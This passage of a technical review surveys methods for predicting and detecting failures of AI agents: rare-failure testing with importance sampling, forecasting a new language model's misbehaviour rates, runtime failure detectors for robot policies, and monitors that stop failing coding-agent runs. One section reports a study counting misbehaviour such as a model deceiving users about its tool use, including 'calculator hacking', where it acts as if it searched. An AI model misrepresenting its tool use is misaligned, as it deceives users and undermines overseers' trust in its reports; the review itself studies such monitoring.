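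The experiments also did not cover a separately trained agent, because each predictor learned from the training history of the agent it tested. For the humanoid search, the researchers used the version of the agent that their method had selected as most reliable. That version might not have been the last, so the predictor's training data could have included runs from it and from later versions. In practice, an engineer may need to test an agent with a new design, or one whose training history belongs to someone else.

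Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, tested this kind of transfer more directly in three simulated tasks. In PredatorPrey, three agents had to catch a fourth, and in CoopNavi, three agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. In both tasks, the predictor learned from a different version of the agents from the one tested. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged walker had to cross rough ground, and the predictor learned from a walker trained with a different algorithm.

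The metric is average precision. For each true failure in the ranked list of situations, it takes the share of situations up to that point that were failures, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the overall failure rate. The last column shows the transferred predictor's score after further training on 150,000 tests of the new agent.

| Task | Trained on another agent | Trained on the tested agent | Transferred, then trained further |
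|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| CoopNavi | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The loss from transfer was small for the walker and severe in CoopNavi. A predictor trained on yet another agent scored 0.31 in CoopNavi but only 0.12 for the walker, so the loss also depends on which agent supplies the data. Further training on 10,000 tests of the new agent, instead of 150,000, raised the CoopNavi score only to 0.21. A faster method reached 0.54 by combining three predictors, but one of the three had already trained on the tested agent.

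The study also supports choosing some tests at random. In PredatorPrey, a testing program that used only high-scoring situations ended with an average precision of 0.13, compared with 0.16 when it chose 20% of its situations at random. At its working threshold, the predictor caught 10% of failures without random tests and 56% with them. However, Yang, Xu and colleagues used importance weights to correct the predictor's training and did not estimate failure rates.

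An outside tester may have no access to earlier versions of the agent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for self-driving cars that needs no knowledge of the car's software. The test uses a model of human driving in place of the car to decide which dangerous traffic situations to make more common, then corrects the crash rate with importance sampling. How much testing this saves depends on how closely the car's failures resemble a human driver's.

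### Estimating the failures of a new language model

Developers of language models also have records from earlier versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with one OpenAI model to forecast how often its successor would misbehave. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They did not use a risk model to choose which conversations to test.

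Across three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the misbehaviour rates after release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts were fixed before the researchers saw the outcomes, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

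The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error from using the old model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. The old conversations therefore covered these failures fairly well, though Williams and colleagues warn that a model with new abilities may fail in ways those conversations don't bring out.

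The method also needs a sample large enough to contain the failure. A sample of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in the 2018 work.

Two other studies from 2026 apply importance sampling to language models, but they build the proposal from the tested model instead of an earlier one. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of school maths problems by varying the names and numbers. Their program repeatedly shifted its sampling towards values that had caused wrong answers, and mixed in some random problems to limit the importance weights. It needed up to 156 times fewer problems than random testing, though in some cases it needed almost as many.

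The errors were often very specific. In one set of problems, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Another version of the model might not share this quirk, which is a reason to train the predictor on data from the tested model when it fails often enough. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and problems with too few failures to study, which is where data from a weaker version would be most useful.

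Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the weaker version themselves. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces a chosen rare output more often, sample responses from the copy, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the copy. These outputs were simple enough for the researchers to check their true probabilities, and the models were small by current standards. The estimates were also rough. For GPT-2 Small, 95% of them typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

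The weights are harder to control than in the 2018 method because they compound with each word of the response. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 words, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. The altered copy may also concentrate on a few kinds of failure that are easy to find. Other kinds then appear rarely in the sample and have very large weights, as the ramp failures did with the swapped scores.

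## Robot failure detectors tested on tasks they were not trained on

A failure detector scores a robot's run as it happens, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person, whereas a predictor that chooses test cases gives its score before the run begins. Most earlier detectors covered only the task they were trained on, which makes them of little use for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People can ask a VLA to do tasks for which nobody has recorded examples, and it is more likely to fail on those. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of VLAs at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones.

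SAFE presents a failure detector of the same name, which learns from several tasks and then monitors the same vision-language-action model (VLA) on other tasks. A new instruction can lead the VLA into situations that the detector's training data did not cover.

### What SAFE reads and how it learns

SAFE uses the internal features from the VLA's last layer, just before the network converts them into movements. Gu and colleagues hoped that these features would indicate failure in much the same way on every task. When they plotted the features of one VLA, π0-FAST, on ten simulated tasks, those from failing runs gathered in one region regardless of the task. In one run, the features moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

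Each robot run in the training data has a single label, 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and every step in the run gets that label. Nobody has to mark when the run went wrong, but the harmless steps before a mistake also get labeled as failures.

There are two versions of the detector. In one, a simple feed-forward network (MLP) gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the score sₜ is the sum of the numbers up to step t. The loss is

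failed run: Σ (t − sₜ); successful run: Σ sₜ.

If the first three steps get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the scores are the running totals 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. The loss is 4.4 if the run failed and 1.6 if it succeeded. The first step's number counts toward all three scores, so training puts the most weight on early steps. The other version uses a recurrent network (LSTM), which carries information from step to step. It outputs one score between 0 and 1 and trains with cross-entropy loss.

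The MLP's score can only rise, so longer runs tend to score higher. LIBERO, the simulator for the ten tasks, ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would appear to separate failures from successes perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all LIBERO runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing scores.

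### From seen to unseen tasks

In LIBERO, the researchers kept three of the ten tasks out of training. They also held out one task in four for each of two robots in another simulator, SimplerEnv, and three of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm. They repeated each experiment three to five times with different tasks held out. The table gives the average AUROC on new runs of the training tasks (seen) and on the held-out tasks (unseen).

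| Policy and setting | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 |

In simulation, the MLP's average fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, but on the real arm it fell by 0.23, to a level that would be hard to use. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common. The features from the real arm's failed and successful runs also overlapped when plotted. The small differences in simulation are uncertain because results on unseen tasks varied widely depending on which tasks were held out.

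A simpler method compares the VLA's current features with the most similar ones from past successes and failures. In simulation, it matched the MLP on seen tasks, scoring 0.81, but did worse than the MLP on unseen tasks, scoring 0.74.

Gu and colleagues report detection time only as curves plotted against accuracy on unseen tasks, and they give no equivalent for seen tasks. On π0-FAST in LIBERO, the MLP flagged 40% of failures after the first step. An alarm this early may partly reflect how hard the task is, because the robot has hardly had time to make a mistake.

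Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, provide a stricter test of timing. They retested SAFE against failure times that an AI model had marked on video. Their score is the percentage of failures caught by that time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20. These are the results for SAFE's LSTM version:

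| What was new in the unseen tasks | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| The combination of skill, objects and layout | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| The skill itself, such as stacking | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| The task, on a real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 |

By this measure, SAFE's score fell by more than a third in every row, and on the real robot it did little better than random alarms. The score fell more for a new skill than for a new combination of familiar elements.

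### Calibrating the alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, engineers need a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from successful runs. Suppose the highest scores in nine successful deliveries by the warehouse robot were

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.72.

The engineers will accept a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. They add one to the number of successful runs they have, nine, and multiply by 0.8 to get 8, so they use the eighth-smallest score, 0.55, as the threshold. If a tenth successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.55 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

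This argument works for any detector, however bad, but it assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the packing table moved and the unfamiliar view added 0.3 to every score, five of the nine deliveries would cross the threshold, although all of them succeeded. A new task could also lower the scores, which would reduce false alarms but cause the detector to miss more failures. Like UNISafe's guarantee, this guarantee does not cover missed failures.

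SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula:

threshold at step t = μₜ + q · σₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful calibration runs at that step and σₜ measures their spread. The program finds how far each calibration run rose above the average at its worst step, in units of σₜ, and sets q from the ranking of those figures. This limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run, under the same assumption of exchangeability.

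Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on successful runs of seen tasks and tested it on unseen ones. The false-alarm rate was close to the target in two of the five settings and above it in the other three. They attribute the higher rates to differences between the scores on seen and unseen tasks. Calibration guarantees may also fail in use without a new task; *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the possible causes.

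Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often thresholds met their targets across 14 training runs. Thresholds set from each run's highest score, as in the warehouse example, met the false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of cases on seen tasks and at most 21% on unseen ones. The misses on seen tasks are consistent with the theory, because conformal calibration controls the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets, and the rate for any one threshold can easily exceed the target. The drop on unseen tasks shows the effect of changing the task.

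The new calibration method limits both false alarms and failures that the detector misses or catches too late. It gives no threshold if the data cannot support both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases. In the remaining cases, the false-alarm limit held 40% to 86% of the time on unseen tasks. The cases without a threshold were probably the hardest, so leaving them out favours the new method in this comparison.

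### Reading the robot's movements instead

Features from a VLA's last layer mix information about how the robot is behaving with information about how the scene looks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that this makes detectors overfit their training tasks. Their detector uses the robot's planned movements instead. Many VLAs plan several movements at a time and replan before finishing them, so each plan overlaps with the next. ActProbe calculates the overall size of the movements in the current plan and the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the old and new plans, which is large when the plan has changed a lot. If the old plan for two overlapping movements was to move the hand forward 2 cm each time, and the new plan is to move it forward 2 cm and then back 1 cm, the difference is (0² + 3²)/2 = 4.5.

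An LSTM computes a failure score from these two numbers, the written task description, and the fraction of the time limit that has passed.

The reported 9.0% lead on unseen tasks is 9.0 percentage points over the MLP version of SAFE, averaged over four settings and using only the first quarter of each run. The last column of the table shows the best result of any other detector in each setting.

| Policy and simulator | SAFE (MLP), seen → unseen | ActProbe, seen → unseen | Best rival, unseen |
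|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.773 → 0.589 | 0.801 → 0.714 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 → 0.679 | 0.763 → 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 → 0.615 | 0.774 → 0.763 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 → 0.710 | 0.700 → 0.738 | 0.731 |
| Average | 0.765 → 0.648 | 0.760 → 0.738 | 0.700 |

SAFE and ActProbe did about equally well on seen tasks, but SAFE lost 12 points on unseen tasks and ActProbe lost 2. ActProbe beat the best competing method in each setting by an average of 3.8 points. SAFE's drop on LIBERO with OpenVLA and π0 was also much larger than in its original tests. The original tests used more of each run, so transfer may be hardest early in a run.

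In two settings, the best competing detector was STAC-Single, which also measures disagreement between overlapping plans but doesn't learn from failed runs. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the original method, STAC, as a way to detect erratic behaviour without failure data. STAC-Single's AUROC was no lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, except with π0, where it was 0.001 lower. These results support the idea that inconsistent plans are a sign of failure on many tasks.

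Much of ActProbe's advantage also comes from the task description. In a test on five categories of RoboCasa tasks, ActProbe's average AUROC was 0.77 with the correct description and 0.67 without one, close to SAFE's 0.66. With a description from a different category, it fell to 0.57. An unusually phrased request might therefore make the detector less accurate.

Podolinsky and colleagues retested the detectors and found the opposite ranking. On unseen tasks, ActProbe scored below both versions of SAFE in all five simulated settings. When the skill was new, for example, ActProbe scored 13.6 and SAFE's LSTM version scored 30.1. Their measure counts only alarms raised by the marked failure time, while AUROC over the first quarter of a run does not have this requirement. Each team was also comparing its own new detector with its rivals'. It is therefore unclear whether ActProbe or SAFE transfers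 better.

The real-robot results are weak and don't show that ActProbe is usable on a new robot. Huang and colleagues applied the detector, which was trained only in simulation, to 24 recorded attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It was right in 11 of them, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for STAC-Single. But a detector that always raised the alarm, or one that never did, would have been right in at least 12, depending on whether most attempts failed or succeeded.

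### Doing without failed runs

SAFE and ActProbe train on failed runs, which can be dangerous to collect. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), trains only on successful runs. It raises an alarm when two warning signs appear together.

FIPER uses two signs of failure. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. FIPER trains a network on observations from successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network copies them poorly on unfamiliar observations, so the mismatch measures novelty. The second sign is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many plans from the policy for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is high when the plans are widely scattered. Variance would be a worse measure because it is also high when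 the policy has two clear and equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. They then tested it with changes such as different block sizes or a rope in a new starting position. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length. It also flagged 35% of successful runs, compared with false-alarm targets of 1% to 10%.

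The theory doesn't rule out such a large gap. FIPER's guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions, and the type of threshold that gave the best overall results has no guarantee. With a type that has one, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. Ten calibration runs are also too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%, under the ranking rule in the warehouse example.

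Each policy in these experiments performed a single task, so Römer and colleagues did not test FIPER on new tasks. Huang and colleagues did, using their own reproduction of FIPER for π0.5 in RoboCasa. Its early AUROC was 0.67 on seen tasks and 0.71 on unseen ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for ActProbe. FIPER therefore did no worse on new tasks, at least in this one setting. Its main drawback may be the extra computation. Gu and colleagues found that sampling ten plans instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

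### Moving a detector to another policy

A detector that works on new tasks may still depend on the policy it was trained with. The three detectors need different kinds of access to that policy.

| Detector | What it needs from the policy | Failed runs for training | Tested on another policy without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Features from the last layer | Yes | No |
| ActProbe | Planned movements | Yes | Yes, from GR00T to π0.5 |
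| FIPER | Encoded observations and many sampled plans | No | No |

SAFE would be hard to transfer even between similar policies. In SimplerEnv, Gu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the two robots because the robots used separately trained copies of π0 with different internal features. SAFE also needs access to those features, which a company that offers its VLA only through an online service might not give to outsiders.

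ActProbe is the only one of the three detectors tested on a different policy without retraining. Its developers trained it on GR00T's runs in RoboCasa and applied it to π0.5 in the same simulator. Its early AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories, while a detector trained on π0.5's own runs averaged 0.74 on unseen tasks. Some of the signal transfers between policies, but in the weakest category the detector was only slightly better than guessing. The old alarm threshold might also fail on a new policy, because a policy that normally makes larger movements could cause many false alarms even if the AUROC is good.

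In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to end runs early when failure seemed likely, which let GR00T learn a task with 2.9 times fewer interactions. They write that this use of ActProbe needed no additional training, but they explain in an appendix that they retrained the detector and reset its threshold after every policy update. They also kept 200 runs from the original policy in the training data to preserve examples of failure. The experiment shows that the detector is easy to update, but not that it remains accurate without retraining when the policy changes.

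### Does training on more tasks help?

Huang and colleagues added pick-and-place tasks to ActProbe's training data one at a time and measured its performance on five held-out tasks of various kinds, such as opening doors and turning on appliances. Performance was high after a few varied training tasks, and the average AUROC reached 0.86 with the full set. Detectors trained on picking and placing, turning or opening transferred best to other categories, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of failures in the training tasks.

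However, each added task came with another 50 runs, so this test, like Mani and colleagues' comparison, doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. In a separate experiment, increasing the runs per task from 50 to 200 also improved the detector, but the researchers tested this only on tasks the detector had been trained on.

Another way to broaden the data is to vary the conditions within each task. *SAFECAST* (2026) changes the camera images or the instruction and runs the unchanged VLA again, which also produces more failures. In one test with OpenVLA, 8 of 50 runs failed in the original calibration set, compared with 94 of 117 in the altered set. If the changes resemble those the robot will meet in use, the calibration runs should also be more like the runs the detector will later monitor.

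Podolinsky and colleagues' results suggest that training a failure detector on many tasks is not enough by itself to make it work as well on new ones. In LIBERO with GR00T, SAFE's LSTM version was trained on seven tasks, and its score dropped 23 points on unseen tasks. On LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark, it was trained on 175 tasks, and its score dropped 24 points. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison.

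## Failure predictors for language-model agents

A predictor that ranks runs well on unseen tasks may have learned what a failing run looks like, or only which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* and find that early in a run, most of the predictors' apparent skill comes from task difficulty.

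In these agents, a language model repeatedly writes a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test, and reads the result. Most of the agents in this section try to fix bugs in real software projects, and a run succeeds if the final code passes the benchmark's tests. Long runs use many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so a reliable early warning of failure could save a lot of computation.

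### How a run becomes training data

The tests give each finished run a single label, success or failure. A monitor has to predict that label before the run ends, so developers train it on prefixes, which are the parts of a run up to some point. The method in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns every run into a series of labelled prefixes, then trains one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. A failed run of 30 steps can therefore supply 30 examples of failure.

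Some predictors use counts from the prefix, such as the number of turns, errors and repeated commands. Others use the text itself or the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Cutting runs at a percentage of their final length can leak information about their outcomes. The length of a 25% prefix depends on the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata. It had an AUROC of 0.63 with 25% prefixes, but 0.57 when they cut runs after a similar but fixed number of turns. Using final length alone as the predictor gave 0.61. They therefore used fixed numbers of turns in their own tests.

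### Counting the pairs

One example uses two tasks from the software project Django. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores each run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, without using any information from the run itself. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of a failed run and a successful run. A pair with tied scores counts as half towards the AUROC.

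| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order | 0 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC, calculated over all runs, is 0.90. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The scores show which task is harder but not which attempts within a task will fail.

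The same split works for any set of runs. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task, then

pooled AUROC = w · within-task AUROC + (1 − w) · cross-task AUROC.

In the example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. (If a dataset includes several models, the cross-task part also contains pairs of runs by different models.)

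The share w shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because each new task adds a few pairs of its own but many with other tasks. With 500 tasks, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, w would be only 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost exactly this figure in a real set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. If a monitor's cross-task ranking stayed the same there, going from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would add only 0.0003 to its pooled AUROC.

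### What repeated attempts reveal

The researchers used three main collections of repeated attempts. The first has 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on code, with three Llama-3 models. The second has 67,074 runs of a similar program, OpenHands, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The third, LiveClawBench, has 6,834 runs by 17 models on assistant tasks in ten domains. Within-task AUROC can be measured only when one model's attempts at a task include both a success and a failure, which was true for between 22% and 28% of model-task pairs.

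In every collection with a reported w, more than 99.93% of pairs compare runs from different units. If a collection has only one model, the two runs in such a pair are always on different tasks. In the SWE-agent and LiveClawBench collections, they can also come from two models working on the same task.

A difficulty oracle tested how well task difficulty alone could predict failure. It scored each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task, using no information from the run itself. For the within-task figure, all attempts at a task received the same score. Otherwise the oracle would have rated every failed attempt as less likely to fail than the successful attempts at the same task, because leaving out a failure lowers the failure rate among the remaining attempts.

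| Predictor | Runs | What it has seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | Other attempts only | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty oracle | OpenHands | Other attempts only | 0.974 | 0.50 |
| Counts and text | SWE-agent | First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Counts and text | OpenHands | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Counts and text | LiveClawBench | Early turns | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
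| Automata | SWE-agent | First turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval | OpenHands | Nothing the agent has done | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |

The OpenHands result is the clearest, because the pooled score is a moderately good 0.66 to 0.67 while the within-task score stays at chance. A predictor that used only the bug report and the name of the software project had a pooled score of 0.62. The 0.66 to 0.67 is higher probably because the agent's first few turns also give some indication of how hard the task is.

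On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty and subject labels gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83, higher than any predictor that used the early turns. A predictor based on past attempts scored 0.89, and adding the full current run raised this only to 0.92. LiveClawBench's within-task figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 1,000 pairs.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a network's hidden states, did no better. The researchers trained them on two further models after one to ten turns, and their within-task AUROC averaged about 0.51. The hidden states almost perfectly revealed which software project the agent was working on, so a probe could easily learn that some projects are harder than others. For one of the two models, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53.

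### Later in the run, and with weaker agents

Failure prediction improves as a run continues. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The comparison uses the same runs throughout, so short runs dropping out cannot explain the increase.

The signal came later with a stronger model. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 147,002 coding runs, including the same OpenHands collection. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent. On the OpenHands runs, within-task AUROC was about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. At 20,000 tokens, 88% of the agents had already run a test, so a lack of activity doesn't explain the weak signal.

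*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar delay for five measures of an agent's uncertainty. Halfway through a run, none had an average AUROC above 0.60. The best measure, the agent's own stated confidence, reached 0.85 only when the run was complete.

Weaker agents' failures are easier to recognise. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent runs after ten turns, it was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association because the models also differ in other ways. If the pattern holds more widely, a monitor that works well on today's agent may do worse on a more capable successor, even if developers retrain the monitor.

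### Whether it pays to stop a run

A monitor with a weak signal might still save computation if stopping a good run did little harm. The researchers tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks each strategy solved. Stopping runs that Automata flagged solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing strategy didn't help either.

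They then simulated better monitors. On one set of runs, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds depend heavily on the setting. On the OpenHands runs, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

The comparison favors the alternative strategy, because it relies on each task's average token usage, calculated from the complete record. A developer with a new set of tasks would have to estimate that average.

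Srinivasan, Li and colleagues tested using a monitor to stop runs and restart them. If the monitor stops an agent after 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens, the agent has only 55,000 left for the new attempt and must explore the code from the beginning. With SWE-agent and the model Qwen3.5, restarting the lowest-scoring half of runs solved 20.7% of tasks within the budget, while letting every run continue solved 28.7% and used slightly fewer tokens.

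The monitor beat restarting the same number of runs at random by 2.0 percentage points. But the researchers split this gain much as they had split the AUROC, and found that 1.75 points came from choosing which tasks to restart. The monitor mostly interrupted runs on hard tasks, which were less likely to have succeeded anyway.

### The case for the monitors

Developers of these monitors have reported substantial savings, and some tried to remove the effect of task difficulty. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data comes from 11 attempts at each task. Part of the training pairs a successful run with a failed run on the same task, cut off at similar points, and rewards the monitor for ranking the two correctly. Because both runs are on the same task, knowing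 its difficulty doesn't help the monitor rank them.

The monitor also learns from partial progress. The researchers replayed the agent's commands, extracted the unfinished code at each stage and counted how many of the previously failing tests it passed. Runs could last up to 100 steps, and the researchers allowed no alarms in the first 20.

With a threshold set to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. With a looser threshold of 25%, restarting the stopped runs raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect the old one's code changes, but only to 66.8% when it couldn't. The successful restarts used 44% more tokens overall, whereas the restarts in *Continue or Restart?* had to fit within the original budget.

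These results don't show how much of the monitor's ability to predict failure is specific to the run, because every reported rate pools runs from 100 test tasks. With a 15% false-alarm target, the monitor caught 58.1% of failures when it had access to the agent's recent steps and 44.9% when it didn't. The recent steps clearly help, but this might be partly because they show that the task is hard.

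Srinivasan, Li and colleagues adapted this monitor and trained it only on pairs of runs from the same task. At 20,000 tokens, its within-task AUROC was 0.50. Their version left out information about partial progress and made a single prediction fairly early in the run, so the original monitor might still detect failures later. The result suggests that pairing runs by task is not enough to produce an early signal.

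*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on an agent's hidden states predict failure from the first round of interaction, two or three rounds before the agent's visible behaviour becomes equally informative. With a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish, stopping runs early saved up to 60.2% of tokens in a crafting game and 54.9% in a simulated online shop. The researchers had several attempts at each task and kept each task's attempts together in either the training or the test data.

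Splitting the data by task prevents a probe from memorising individual tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such cues were available before the model had written any code. A probe could already predict whether the code would be correct, and even prompt length predicted this better than chance.

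The choice of agents may also explain part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues used small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), whose failures may be easier to recognise. If the only aim is to save tokens, stopping after one round on a task the agent will fail is useful whether the probe has detected a bad run or a hard task.

### What follows for a new task or a new model

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their predictors on tasks left out of training, so their results apply directly to claims about new tasks. A monitor can have a good pooled AUROC on unseen tasks without being able to recognise a failing run. However, they mostly trained new predictors on each collection of runs rather than transferring a trained one between models.

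Two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the other. But difficulty estimates can also mislead. Using the SWE-agent models' success rates to choose tasks for the OpenHands runs led to 46 solved tasks, compared with 53 when starting with no information.

We can only infer what happens to a monitor that has learned task difficulty when the tasks or the agent change. On a new kind of task, the old cues may no longer apply, since a long bug report might indicate a hard problem in one project and a careful reporter in another. With a better model, the tasks may keep much the same order of difficulty while the failure rates fall. Suppose the new agent solves the hard Django task six times in ten instead of once. The old predictor still gives all ten runs a score of 0.9, so a rule that stops any run above 0.5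 would stop six runs that would have succeeded, up from one.

Whether it is a problem for a failure predictor to learn task difficulty depends on how the predictor is used. Uesato and colleagues' predictor scored starting conditions before a run began, so it needed to learn how difficult they were. Knowing a task's difficulty can also help a developer decide whether to attempt it or which model to use, but it can't justify stopping one attempt at a task and continuing another.

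### Predictors applied to another model

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on agents. They trained a monitor on runs of Qwen3.6-27B and applied it, without further training, to other models. For two of those models, they also trained a separate monitor on the model's own runs for comparison.

| Agent | False-alarm target | Failures caught, transferred monitor | Failures caught, own monitor | Tokens saved, transferred monitor | Tokens saved, own monitor |
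|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 34.7% | 39.8% | 15.7% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 5% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 32.3% | 54.2% |

The transferred monitor caught roughly as many failures as the other monitor in three of the four cases, but it saved fewer tokens in all four. Since the two monitors stopped similar numbers of runs, the transferred one probably raised its alarms later. At the 5% target, it also saved 16% of tokens on Gemini 3 Flash, a model available only through an online service.

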